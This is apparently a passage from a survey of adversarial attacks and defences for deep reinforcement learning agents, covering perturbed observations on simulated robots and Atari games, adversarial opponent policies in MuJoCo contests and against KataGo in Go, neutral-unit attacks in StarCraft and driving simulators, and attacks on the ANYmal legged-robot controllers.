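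Solving this problem exactly would give the strongest possible attack. A network trained with PPO may learn a weaker one, so Zhang and colleagues put "optimal" in quotation marks.

SA-RL has to choose as many numbers as the observation contains, which is 11 for Hopper, 111 for Ant and 28,224 for an Atari game. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) introduces PA-AD, an attack that avoids this by searching among actions instead, since a false observation matters only through the action it causes. An action in Ant consists of eight torques, and an Atari game has at most 18 joystick and button combinations.

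PA-AD splits the work between a learned "director" and an "actor" that learns nothing. At each step the director sees the true state and proposes an action $\hat a$ that it wants the victim to take. The actor uses the victim's gradients to look for the observation within the budget that brings the victim closest to it:

$$\hat s=\arg\min_{x\in B(s)}\lVert\pi(x)-\hat a\rVert$$

The victim acts on $\hat s$, and the director learns from the reversed reward. If the victim samples its actions from learned probabilities, the director instead picks a direction in which to shift those probabilities, and the actor shifts them as far that way as the budget allows. Sun and colleagues proved that some attack of this kind is as strong as any other attack, so in principle the narrower search still includes a strongest attack. The proof assumes that the actor solves its part exactly, but in practice its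 solution is approximate. Unlike SA-RL, PA-AD needs white-box access.

### What planning adds on robots and in Atari

Sun and colleagues attacked ordinary PPO agents using the budgets from the 2021 paper. Each number in the table is an average return over 50 episodes.

| Robot | Budget | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.075 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
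| Walker2d | 0.05 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.15 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant | 0.15 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

The Robust Sarsa attack makes HalfCheetah and Ant nearly stop. The learned attackers make them run backwards, which earns negative rewards for as long as the episode lasts. When Hopper or Walker2d falls, the episode ends, so the score stays near zero and can hardly go far below it.

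Random noise reduced return by 34% on Hopper, 33% on Walker2d, 23% on HalfCheetah and only 7% on Ant, even though Ant's budget is twice Hopper's. This fits the linear estimate, in which random changes cancel out more completely when there are more inputs.

In Atari, Sun and colleagues trained SA-RL and PA-AD for the same number of steps. The column "best untrained attack" gives the lowest score under any of four attacks: MAD, Huang and colleagues' FGSM attack, a version of FGSM with momentum, and an attack that steers DQN towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

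| Game and victim | Budget | No attack | Random noise | SA-RL | MAD | Best untrained attack | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing, DQN | 0.001 | 96 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 52 | 19 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.0002 | 21 | 21 | 20 | 15 | −14 | −21 |
| RoadRunner, DQN | 0.0005 | 46,278 | 44,725 | 43,615 | 36,074 | 5,765 | 0 |
| Freeway, DQN | 0.0003 | 34 | 34 | 34 | 22 | 12 | 9 |
| Seaquest, DQN | 0.0005 | 10,650 | 8,177 | 8,152 | 5,718 | 2,337 | 2,304 |
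| Alien, DQN | 0.00075 | 1,623 | 1,650 | 1,693 | 869 | 775 | 256 |
| Tutankham, DQN | 0.00075 | 227 | 221 | 202 | 130 | 26 | 0 |
| Breakout, A2C | 0.0005 | 356 | 355 | 353 | 304 | 74 | 44 |
| Seaquest, A2C | 0.005 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 1,752 | 46 | 46 | 4 |
| Pong, A2C | 0.0005 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 18 | −11 | −13 |
| Alien, A2C | 0.001 | 1,615 | 1,629 | 1,661 | 1,482 | 940 | 507 |
| Tutankham, A2C | 0.001 | 258 | 260 | 260 | 196 | 134 | 71 |
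| RoadRunner, A2C | 0.002 | 34,367 | 35,851 | 36,550 | 31,856 | 5,410 | 2,773 |

SA-RL did about as much harm as random noise. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the size of the problem it has to learn. It probably also struggles to start learning, because an untrained attacker outputs something close to random noise, which at this size hardly affects an Atari agent. Its early attempts therefore all earn nearly the same reward and give it little to learn from. PA-AD's director only has to pick an action, and the actor's gradient step makes most attempts affect the agent. PA-AD drove the DQN agent in Pong to the worst possible score with changes of a twentieth of a grey level.

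The difference in normalised drop best shows how much planning adds. None of these papers reports the return of a robot acting at random, so this comparison uses zero as the return floor for the robots, as it does for every game except Pong. PA-AD's normalised drop exceeds that of the best untrained attack by 12 percentage points on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, 20 on Hopper and 50 on Ant. In Atari the median difference is 11 points, ranging from almost zero for DQN in Seaquest to 34 in Boxing. Apart from Ant, the differences for the robots look similar to those for the Atari games.

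Measured against MAD instead, PA-AD gains 31 to 76 points on the robots, with a median of 43, and a median of 60 in Atari. MAD is a weak attack in most games because it can change the action probabilities a lot without changing which action is most likely, so PA-AD's lead over it reflects more than planning. The smaller lead over the best untrained attack may understate the benefit of planning, because a better attack can gain little in a game where FGSM has already removed 80% or 90% of the score.

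### Robots trained to withstand attack

Early attempts to defend the victim by training it on attacked observations did badly. In the 2020 experiments, a Hopper agent that spent half its training under a weak attack scored 174 points even when nobody attacked it. Zhang and colleagues instead proposed SA-PPO, the counterpart of SA-DQN for robots. It trains on clean observations and penalises the largest change in the victim's torques that any observation in $B(s)$ could cause. They derived the penalty from a bound they proved on how much an attack can reduce return.

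The 2021 paper again trained agents under attack, this time against a stronger opponent. Its method, ATLA (alternating training with learned adversaries), trains an SA-RL attacker against a frozen victim, then trains the victim against the frozen attacker, and repeats. The victim also has a memory, a recurrent network called an LSTM, because a sequence of false observations may reveal the true state even when a single one can hide it. In the grid world, a controller with eight memory states almost completely cancelled the attack.

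Memory did not help much without ATLA training and the SA-PPO penalty. On Ant, a PPO agent with an LSTM fell to a reward of −513 under the strongest attack in the 2021 paper. ATLA reached 33 without memory, 716 with it, and 3,765 with both memory and the SA-PPO penalty. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA replaces the SA-RL attacker with PA-AD. The table gives results for all three kinds of robust agent, and its ATLA agents have both memory and the penalty.

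| Robot | Victim | No attack | Random noise | MAD | Robust Sarsa | SA-RL | PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (0.075) | SA-PPO | 3,705 | 2,710 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 | 856 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 | 1,232 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 3,449 | 3,325 | 3,145 | 3,002 | 1,529 | 2,521 |
| Walker2d (0.05) | SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,867 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 | 1,042 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 | 1,224 |
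| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,178 | 4,129 | 4,024 | 3,966 | 3,450 | 2,248 |
| HalfCheetah (0.15) | SA-PPO | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 | 2,512 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 | 2,576 |
| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 6,289 | 6,215 | 5,961 | 5,226 | 4,872 | 3,840 |
| Ant (0.15) | SA-PPO | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 | −1,296 |
| | ATLA-PPO | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 | 220 |
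| | PA-ATLA-PPO | 5,469 | 5,496 | 5,328 | 4,124 | 3,694 | 2,986 |

Results for the Ant agents show how much a robustness score depends on the attacks available at the time. Under SA-RL, the strongest attack known in early 2021, the SA-PPO agent scored 2,511 points and the ATLA agent 3,765. Under PA-AD with the same budget, they scored −1,296 and 220.

PA-ATLA agents have the highest minimum score across the attacks tested on all four robots. On Hopper, SA-RL lowers their score the most, to 1,529 points, compared with 2,521 under PA-AD. They were trained against PA-AD, so they may have learned to resist that attack in particular. In theory, SA-RL and PA-AD do equal damage if both reach their optimum. Where the scores under the two attacks differ, at least one attack has not reached its optimum, so the true worst case may be lower than any score in that row of the table.

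### Why robust training slows robots down

SA-PPO made the HalfCheetah agent more robust but halved its return when there was no attack. *On the Tension between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) argues that this trade-off comes from the training, not the task. Zhang and colleagues had proved in 2020 that, under attack, there may be no policy that is best in every state. Li and colleagues consider only false observations for which the best action is the same as in the true state. Under that restriction, the best policy without an attack is also the best one under attack. The restriction is hard to satisfy for robots, because the ideal torque usually shifts at least slightly with the joint angles.

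In experiments by Li and colleagues, training against the strongest attacker produced a much slower policy, even though it should find the policy that is best in both senses if one exists. They explain this by the shape of the training objective. A strong attacker sharply lowers the return of every policy that is still fragile, including those between a mediocre policy and a good one. Gradient training improves a policy in small steps, so it gets stuck at the mediocre policy instead of passing through the lower-return ones. In a toy problem, about a third of starting policies ended up at a poor solution of this kind.

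Their remedy, BAR-PPO, combines PPO's ordinary objective with training against a weaker attacker. Like MAD, this attacker maximises the change in the victim's action distribution instead of minimising the victim's return. They compared BAR-PPO with SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR. RADIAL computes the usual PPO loss for the worst actions an attacker could cause. WocaR estimates each action's worst-case return and favours actions with high estimates. Li and colleagues retrained every method 17 times and took the median agent. Each table cell gives the clean return, then the lowest return under six attacks, including SA-RL and PA-AD.

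| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,081 / 79 | 4,662 / 336 | 5,048 / −213 | 5,381 / −3,107 |
| Against the strongest attacker | 2,101 / 1,001 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 1,709 / 1,648 |
| SA-PPO | 3,518 / 1,286 | 4,875 / 997 | 4,780 / 1,443 | 5,367 / 2,355 |
| RADIAL | 3,254 / 993 | 2,531 / 426 | 4,739 / 1,327 | 4,358 / 2,364 |
| WocaR | 3,629 / 1,171 | 4,226 / 1,064 | 4,723 / 2,270 | 4,069 / 1,830 |
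| BAR-PPO | 3,684 / 1,340 | 4,732 / 2,699 | 4,837 / 3,181 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against a weaker attacker, as BAR-PPO does, produced better results even in the worst case. Li and colleagues measure robustness by the share of its clean return that an agent loses under attack. By that measure, the HalfCheetah robot trained against the strongest attacker is more robust, since it lost 24% and BAR-PPO's lost 34%. But it is so slow that even undisturbed it covers far less ground than BAR-PPO's robot does under attack.

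Progress on Hopper is slight: all the robust agents score between 993 and 1,340, and BAR-PPO still loses 64% of its clean return. It is also unclear whether BAR-PPO improves on the best agents of 2021, because the main comparison leaves out ATLA and PA-ATLA. Sun and colleagues' PA-ATLA agents had higher worst scores than BAR-PPO on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, but the scores come from different victims and separately trained attackers, so they don't show which method is better.

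Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, also hold the training attacker back, but by a different amount in each state. They give the example of a narrow bridge. A strong attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible, so the agent learns nothing from it, while the same attack on open ground does little harm. Their rule is that an attack must leave a fraction $\alpha$ of the return at stake within reach:

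$$Q_{\text{attack}}(s,a)\;\ge\;Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(Q_{\text{clean}}(s,a)-Q_{\text{worst}}(s,a)\big)$$

Each Q-value here is for a policy adapted to that condition. If an action has a Q-value of 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, $\alpha=0.6$ means that a well-adapted agent must still be able to earn a return of 68. During training, a network estimates the return for attacks of different sizes, and the attacker draws most of its attacks from the sizes that satisfy the rule.

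Schott and colleagues fine-tuned a SAC agent on HalfCheetah for 30 million steps. Agents trained with a single attack size coped well with that size and worse with others. Training with random sizes protected against a wider range. The agent trained with $\alpha=0.6$ did better than both, at every attack size and with no attack at all. The experiment covered only one robot, with three training runs per setting, and the main tests used the same gradient attack as the training, with an $\ell_2$ budget. How the agent would perform against SA-RL or PA-AD is unknown.

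### How far to trust the worst scores

The strength of a learned attack depends on how the attacker is trained. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) trains each attacker with both PPO and SAC and reports results against an ordinary SAC agent on Ant with a clean return of 6,583. At a budget of 0.15, the SA-RL attack cut that return to −725 when the attacker was trained with PPO and to −1,953 when it was trained with SAC. For PA-AD, the figures were −7 and −1,047. Random noise alone cut this agent's return to 996, whereas the PPO agent on Ant had lost only 7% to noise, so Ant's many inputs evidently do not protect every agent.

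The same paper's robust agent scored 6,719 without an attack. Its lowest score, 2,757, came from PGD on its Q-values, while the four learned attackers reduced its score to between 3,684 and 5,152. A learned attacker could in principle copy whatever PGD does in each state, so all four fell well short of the strongest attack.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, found a systematic reason for such failures. The training settings that produce the strongest attacker against one agent often produce a weak one against another, so an agent can look robust because nobody tuned an attacker for it. They tested each agent against 2,328 learned attackers, whereas earlier work typically used 30 to 200.

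Andam and colleagues' training method, Advis, estimates the return under attack without training an attacker. It bounds how far any allowed observation could shift the victim's torques and uses these bounds to construct a worst-case policy that makes good actions as unlikely as possible. It then reweights the episodes already collected for PPO by how probable their actions would be under that policy. They report that Advis achieves better worst-case returns than earlier methods under this larger test.

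In *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the same three researchers address how to balance speed and robustness. SA-PPO, RADIAL and WocaR all add a penalty with a fixed weight, usually chosen by trying several values. The new method raises the weight during training while the agent falls short of a robustness target and lowers it once the agent meets the target.

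The budgets have barely changed. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a library and benchmark, still uses 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d and 0.15 for HalfCheetah. This makes results easier to compare across years, but a single limit implies that every joint angle and velocity is equally easy to falsify. *Beyond $L_\infty$-Norm Sets* (2026) instead sets a separate limit for each number in the observation, lets these limits vary with the robot's state, and adapts MAD and PA-AD to search within them.

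## Attacks by an opponent: simulated robot contests and Go

SA-RL and PA-AD only work if the attacker can change the victim's sensor readings. A pedestrian, for example, can step in front of a self-driving car but cannot add noise to its camera image. In *Adversarial Policies*, Adam Gleave and colleagues tested whether an attacker who cannot change those readings could still make a trained agent fail by playing against it.

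### Turning a two-player game into a training problem

In a two-player game, the next state depends on the adversary's action $a_\alpha$ and the victim's action $a_\nu$. If both players kept learning, the adversary would be chasing a moving target. Gleave and colleagues freeze the victim, because developers of safety-critical systems usually validate a model and then stop changing it. As with SA-RL, the victim's behaviour then becomes part of the attacker's environment:

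$$T_\alpha(s'\mid s,a_\alpha)=\sum_{a_\nu}\pi_\nu(a_\nu\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a_\alpha,a_\nu)$$

$T$ gives the probability of the next state when both players' actions are known, and $T_\alpha$ gives it when only the adversary's action is known. The adversary is the only player left to train, and its actions are normal moves rather than false observations as in SA-RL. The attacker only needs to play many games against the victim, without knowing $T_\alpha$ or the victim's network.

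The exploitability of a victim's policy is how much more the best possible opponent wins against it than against a perfect player. Nobody can compute this for a large game, but a trained adversary's results against the policy give a lower bound.

### Robots that fall over without being touched

The victims came from a set of agents that Bansal and colleagues released in 2018. Each had trained by self-play, against randomly chosen older versions of its opponent, for 680 to 1,360 million time steps. The contests take place in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner has to cross a finish line and a humanoid blocker has to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shoot-out. In Sumo Humans, a player wins by staying on its feet after the other has fallen, and Sumo Ants is the same contest with four-legged bodies. Each agent observes its own joints and the positions of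 its opponent's joints.

Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with PPO for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the victim's training. This took about eight hours on four processor cores. The adversary received a reward only at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. The researchers trained five adversaries per victim and compared the best one with opponents that moved at random, opponents that did not move, and the normally trained opponents from the 2018 set.

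In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86% of games as the blocker, compared with 47% for the normally trained blocker. The adversary never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without any contact. Random and motionless blockers won less than 1% of games, so seeing an unusual opponent is not enough to make the runner fall.

A two-player game has no single clean return because the victim's score depends on its opponent. The runner won 53% of games against the normal blocker, over 99% against a motionless one and 14% against the adversary. With zero wins as the floor, the result against the adversary is a normalised drop of 74% from the normal-blocker baseline and about 86% from the motionless-blocker baseline. In Kick and Defend, random and motionless opponents already won as many as 30% to 50% of games, so part of any adversary's win rate there comes from kickers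 that miss even when they aren't under attack.

The adversary in Sumo Humans learned to kneel in the middle of the ring, since lying down would count as a fall and lose the game. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it. The adversary won 62% and 45% of games against the other two victims, less than the normally trained opponents did.

### Hiding the opponent from the victim

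The adversarial blocker might have won You Shall Not Pass by physically obstructing the runner. To test this, Gleave and colleagues made a "masked" runner, whose observation of the blocker always showed a typical starting position. The table gives the share of games the blocker won.

| Blocker | Runner sees the blocker | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

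Masking hurts the runner against a normal blocker but makes it almost unbeatable against the adversary. The adversary therefore wins by influencing what the runner observes, even though every observation is accurate. The other contests show a similar pattern, though less clearly.

The table also shows that these players cannot be ranked from best to worst. The normal blocker usually beats the masked runner, and the masked runner beats the adversary, but the adversary does far better than the normal blocker against the runner that can see. Self-play works best when players can be ranked this way, because an agent that beats its older versions will then also beat weaker opponents it has not trained against.

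Gleave and colleagues suspected that a victim becomes easier to attack as the adversary controls more of its observation. They compared two sumo contests, Sumo Humans and Sumo Ants, in which the opponent's joint positions take up 24 and 15 numbers of the victim's observation, respectively. The adversaries won far less often in Sumo Ants. This fits the hypothesis but is weak evidence for it, because a four-legged robot is also much harder to topple than a two-legged one.

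Retraining the runner against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its skill against the normal blocker. A runner trained against both did better, although the normal blocker's win rate against it still rose from 48% to 57%. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the attack on the retrained runners, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the first. They won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, so the retraining had at least stopped adversaries from winning without contact.

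### Beating a superhuman Go program

The humanoid agents played below human level, so their failures might have reflected a lack of skill. Wang, Gleave and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). In the board game Go, players take turns placing stones on a grid to surround territory, and they capture a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it.

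KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the probability of winning, and a tree search uses the network to explore possible continuations. The number of "visits" measures how much KataGo searches before each move. Without search, it plays at about the level of a top-100 European player, and at 4,096 visits it is much stronger than any human.

The attacker in these experiments can run KataGo's network on any position, but cannot read its parameters or compute gradients through it. This is more access than the robot adversaries had, but less than a white-box attack requires. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary from scratch on games against a frozen KataGo, using only the adversary's own moves as training data. The adversary also uses search. Normal search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searcher does, so Wang and colleagues changed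 it to use KataGo's network for the victim's moves. An untrained adversary would lose every game against KataGo, so training began against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

The first adversary that Wang and colleagues trained won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's training. It tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. The computer scoring rules gave KataGo no credit for territory in which the adversary had left a few stray stones. Human players would usually agree that such stones are dead and remove them, so the attack depends heavily on these scoring rules. Wang and colleagues blocked the attack by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000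 test games.

A second adversary, trained against the protected program, found a more serious weakness. The adversary places a small group of stones, lets KataGo form a ring around it, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the group inside it, as an amateur would, but does not do so in time. For most of the game, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the adversary captures the ring.

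This cyclic adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without search, and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. Against the unprotected program it won 97.3% at 4,096 visits, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, although the last two figures come from only 50 games each. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, so extra search is not a practical defence. The adversary used 600 visits per move, and using more did not help it.

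Wang and colleagues report that the attack took 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The amount matters because an attacker with enough computation could train a stronger Go program, which would beat KataGo without revealing any particular flaw. The cyclic adversary is not a stronger program, since it loses to human amateurs.

Other Go programs share the weakness. With no further training, the adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both also superhuman. These rates are low, but the adversary's search was still predicting KataGo's moves rather than theirs. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would almost always be enough for a human professional to beat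 any opponent.

### Three defences and how they failed

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions with a cyclic attack under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo at 32 visits. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new network, it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

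Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks trained in the same way and tried two other defences. They judge an attack partly by how much compute it takes relative to the victim's training. A copy of the victim takes 100% and wins half its games, so an attack is remarkable only if it takes much less compute or wins much more often. The table shows their results for cyclic attacks alongside the earlier results. They estimate 10% for the first attack, rather than 14%, because their estimate of KataGo's training compute is higher.

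| Victim | Attacker's share of victim's computation | Attacker's wins at 4,096 visits | At 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, no defence | 10% | 97% | not given (72% at ten million) |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 13% | 47% | not given |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 13% | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 9% | 75% | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 26% | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 467% | not given | 78% |

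The attackers' win rates rose from May 2023 to May 2024 even though KataGo kept training on cyclic positions. Each network faced a different attacker, so the rise does not mean that the training backfired. The results show that one attacker's low win rate is a poor predictor of the next attacker's.

Tseng and colleagues also found a way to beat the December 2023 network without a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones. It then needs to capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the move, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo makes this mistake even though its network has an input that marks moves this rule forbids. The attack won 91% of games at 512 visits, well above the 64 that Tseng and colleagues regard as superhuman, but worked less well when KataGo searched more.

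The researchers' own first defence was an arms race of nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo, with 18% of its training games played against the latest adversary, and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against the adversary it had trained on, at 256 visits. The final adversary still beat the final KataGo in 59% of games at 4,096 visits. All the adversaries captured rings of stones, but the rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. These differences seem minor to people, but a defence that KataGo learned against one shape often failed against another.

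A separate adversary that had never played the intermediate versions also rediscovered the cyclic attack, using 5% of the victim's computation. It won 81% of games when the victim searched with 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the arms race made the program harder to beat when it searched more. The program also lost some normal strength, and with equal search, the unprotected 2022 network beat the final defended one in 66% of games.

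In the last defence, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods. Its developer had suggested that this network learns a local test for whether a group is safe, and that the test fails on large rings. The new program won two of three games against professionals and reached roughly top-human level at 32,768 visits, but a retrained cyclic adversary beat it in 78% of games even when the program used twice as many visits. The weakness is therefore not due to convolution alone. The result is weaker evidence about how much computation an attack needs, because the attacker used more than four times as much as the victim, which had been trained only briefly.

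### Why exact observations did not protect the victim

KataGo observes the board exactly, and its opponent can only place a stone or pass. The adversary succeeds by steering the game into legal positions that KataGo misjudges, much as the robot adversaries adopted postures to which their victims reacted badly. Defenses that limit a perturbation budget $\epsilon$ or filter out false inputs therefore do not apply. Masking the blocker helped the runner because the runner could cross the line without seeing it, but the same defense would not work for a Go program, whose only input is the board.

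Search gives limited protection, probably because the network that evaluates positions during the search makes the same mistake. KataGo can search many moves ahead and still evaluate the ring of stones as safe unless the search reaches the capture.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause. Idealised self-play provably reaches a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. In a zero-sum game, such a strategy has no exploitable weakness. Real training stops well short of equilibrium, and a program that practises against itself rarely meets an opponent that plays badly in the way needed to build a dangerous ring. Tseng and colleagues suggest training against a varied population of opponents, or with methods designed to approach an equilibrium, but did not test either against these attacks.

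An agent can beat strong players and still play some positions incorrectly. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) studies this in Connect Four and Chomp, where an exact solver can check an agent's moves. Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, far too many for a solver, so researchers have to find a Go agent's errors by attacking it.

### Bystanders in StarCraft and on the road

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, and a perfect player can guarantee itself a minimum result against any opponent. Even a perfect player has no such guarantee in tasks that need cooperation. Gleave and colleagues therefore left out driving, where the best possible driver still depends on other drivers behaving reasonably.

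*Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) shows that an unrestricted attack can be misleading. In a cooperative coin-collecting game, the adversary cut every victim's reward to zero by collecting no coins, which revealed nothing about the victims. The paper instead restricts the adversary to behaviour that would be sensible with at least one possible partner. An agent trained by self-play earned a reward of 0.98 in training, 0.96 with one such adversary and 0.16 with another. In another test, a self-play agent earned 240 with a copy of itself but 4.6 with a sensible but badly matched partner.

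Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, consider an attacker that takes no part in the victim's task. Most of their tests use small battles in the strategy game StarCraft II, where the victims control one army and the game's built-in program controls the other. The attacker controls neutral units that do not directly harm the victims. These units moved at random during the victims' training. Peng and colleagues then stopped training the victims and trained the neutral units to make the victims lose.

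The attacker does not know the victims' rewards, so it cannot just reverse their sign. Peng and colleagues instead reward it for damage to the victims and for delays to their task, with weights set by hand. A neutral unit sees only part of the battlefield, so they train an LSTM network $M$ to estimate the reward at each step from what the attacker observes, $o_t$. Only the outcome of the whole episode, $R_{\text{end}}$, is known, and the network learns to make its estimates add up to it by minimising

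$$L=\Big(R_{\text{end}}-\sum_t M(o_t)\Big)^2 .$$

Two of their tasks come from Highway-env, a family of simplified driving simulators that includes highway-v0. Both tasks have three attacking cars and two others, with three victim cars in the motorway task and one in the intersection task. The table gives the victims' win rates, and the normalised drop uses zero wins as its floor.

| Task | No attack | Under attack | Normalised drop |
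|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft, one marine on each side | 100% | 4% | 96% |
| StarCraft, one colossus against 30 zerglings | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| StarCraft, eight marines on each side | 95% | 8% | 92% |
| StarCraft, mixed armies of ten | 96% | 0% | 100% |
| Motorway | 100% | 12% | 88% |
| Intersection | 72% | 28% | 61% |

These are large drops, but the table has no random-bystander baseline to show how much of the harm comes from learned behaviour. The baseline matters most in driving, because a car can block a lane or cause a crash that no driver could avoid, whereas a neutral marine that never shoots can only affect the battle indirectly. The win rates don't distinguish such cases from real mistakes by the victim.

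Peng and colleagues compared their reward with the one used in earlier attacks, which relies on the adversary's own gain in the game. They report that with eight marines on each side, the new reward lowered the victims' win rate by about 80% and the old one by 20%. On the motorway, the reductions were 90% and 25%. The gap was smaller at the intersection, where they were 45% and 30%. On a harder StarCraft map where six units face eight, both attacks produced a 90% reduction, which suggests that victims with little margin for error fail under almost any interference.

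Retraining the victims against three fixed attackers on one StarCraft map raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80%, but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%. With PATROL, a defence designed for two-player contests, the single marine won 82% of games under attack, but 38% after Peng and colleagues changed the number of attackers and retrained them. With CAMP, which protects against noisy observations, the marine won 6%. At the intersection, the victim trained with CAMP won 44% under attack and the ordinary victim 28%. Peng and colleagues conclude that such defences have no effect on this kind of attack, but that is too strong given the intersection result.

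*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains a driving agent against an adversary that chooses the paths of other vehicles. It models driving as a zero-sum game between the two and proves that alternating updates reach a Nash equilibrium in an idealised setting. Idealised self-play has a similar guarantee, but KataGo, which was trained by self-play, still lost ring-shaped groups of stones.

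## Attacks on legged robots and on controllers with safety limits

The attacks on Hopper, Ant and the other simulated walkers could shift every sensor reading, and the ordinary victims had been trained without disturbances. But developers usually train controllers for real robots in simulation with random pushes, sensor noise and varied physics, a practice called domain randomisation. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used the four-legged robot ANYmal to test whether learned attacks still work on such controllers.

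The attacks targeted two controllers. One is a small network that controls walking without any view of the terrain. The other, by Miki and colleagues, also uses scans of the ground and has a memory. It was used in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, an underground robot competition, and rarely fails in the field.

### Limits based on real conditions

Shi and colleagues wanted disturbances that a working robot could plausibly meet. The table shows what their attacker could do to the Miki controller.

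| Target | What the attacker changes | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | walking speed forwards and sideways; turning speed | ±0.5 m/s; ±0.5 rad/s |
| Observations | the robot's estimate of its roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| External forces | pushes on the feet | ±15 N, about the weight of 1.5 kg |

The 3° limit is based on motion-capture measurements, which showed that the robot's orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost that much when it walked on flat indoor ground. The attacker cannot alter the joint angles, because modern joint sensors have negligible errors. It also cannot change the error it adds to any other value by more than a tenth of the maximum allowed error per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error takes at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to 3°.

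### Training an attacker to cause falls

Shi and colleagues trained their attacker in the same way as SA-RL, but SA-RL's reversed reward did not work in their setting. A fall ends the episode with a reward of 0, while a robot that walks badly keeps collecting penalties for poor tracking and high torques. An attacker that minimises return can therefore do better by keeping the robot upright. In Hopper, by contrast, the robot earns a bonus for staying upright, so the attacker does better by making it fall.

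Shi and colleagues instead penalised the attacker for every step without a failure, and added smaller rewards for signs of instability:

$$r_{\text{adv}}=-1+c_1\,g_z+c_2\,(\omega_x^2+\omega_y^2)+c_3\sum_j\max\!\Big(0,\frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\text{lim},j}}-1\Big)$$

The value of $g_z$ is −1 when the robot is standing, and it increases as the robot tips over. $\omega_x$ and $\omega_y$ measure how fast the body rolls and pitches, and the last term grows when a joint torque $\tau_j$ exceeds its limit. The attacker learned to topple the robot after 240 training iterations. It needed 650 iterations without the tilt and shaking terms, and 720 without the torque term.

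The output of an attacker trained this way tends to jump between its extreme values, which real sensor errors seldom do. Shi and colleagues therefore penalized large weights in the attacker's network, which makes its output change smoothly as the robot moves.

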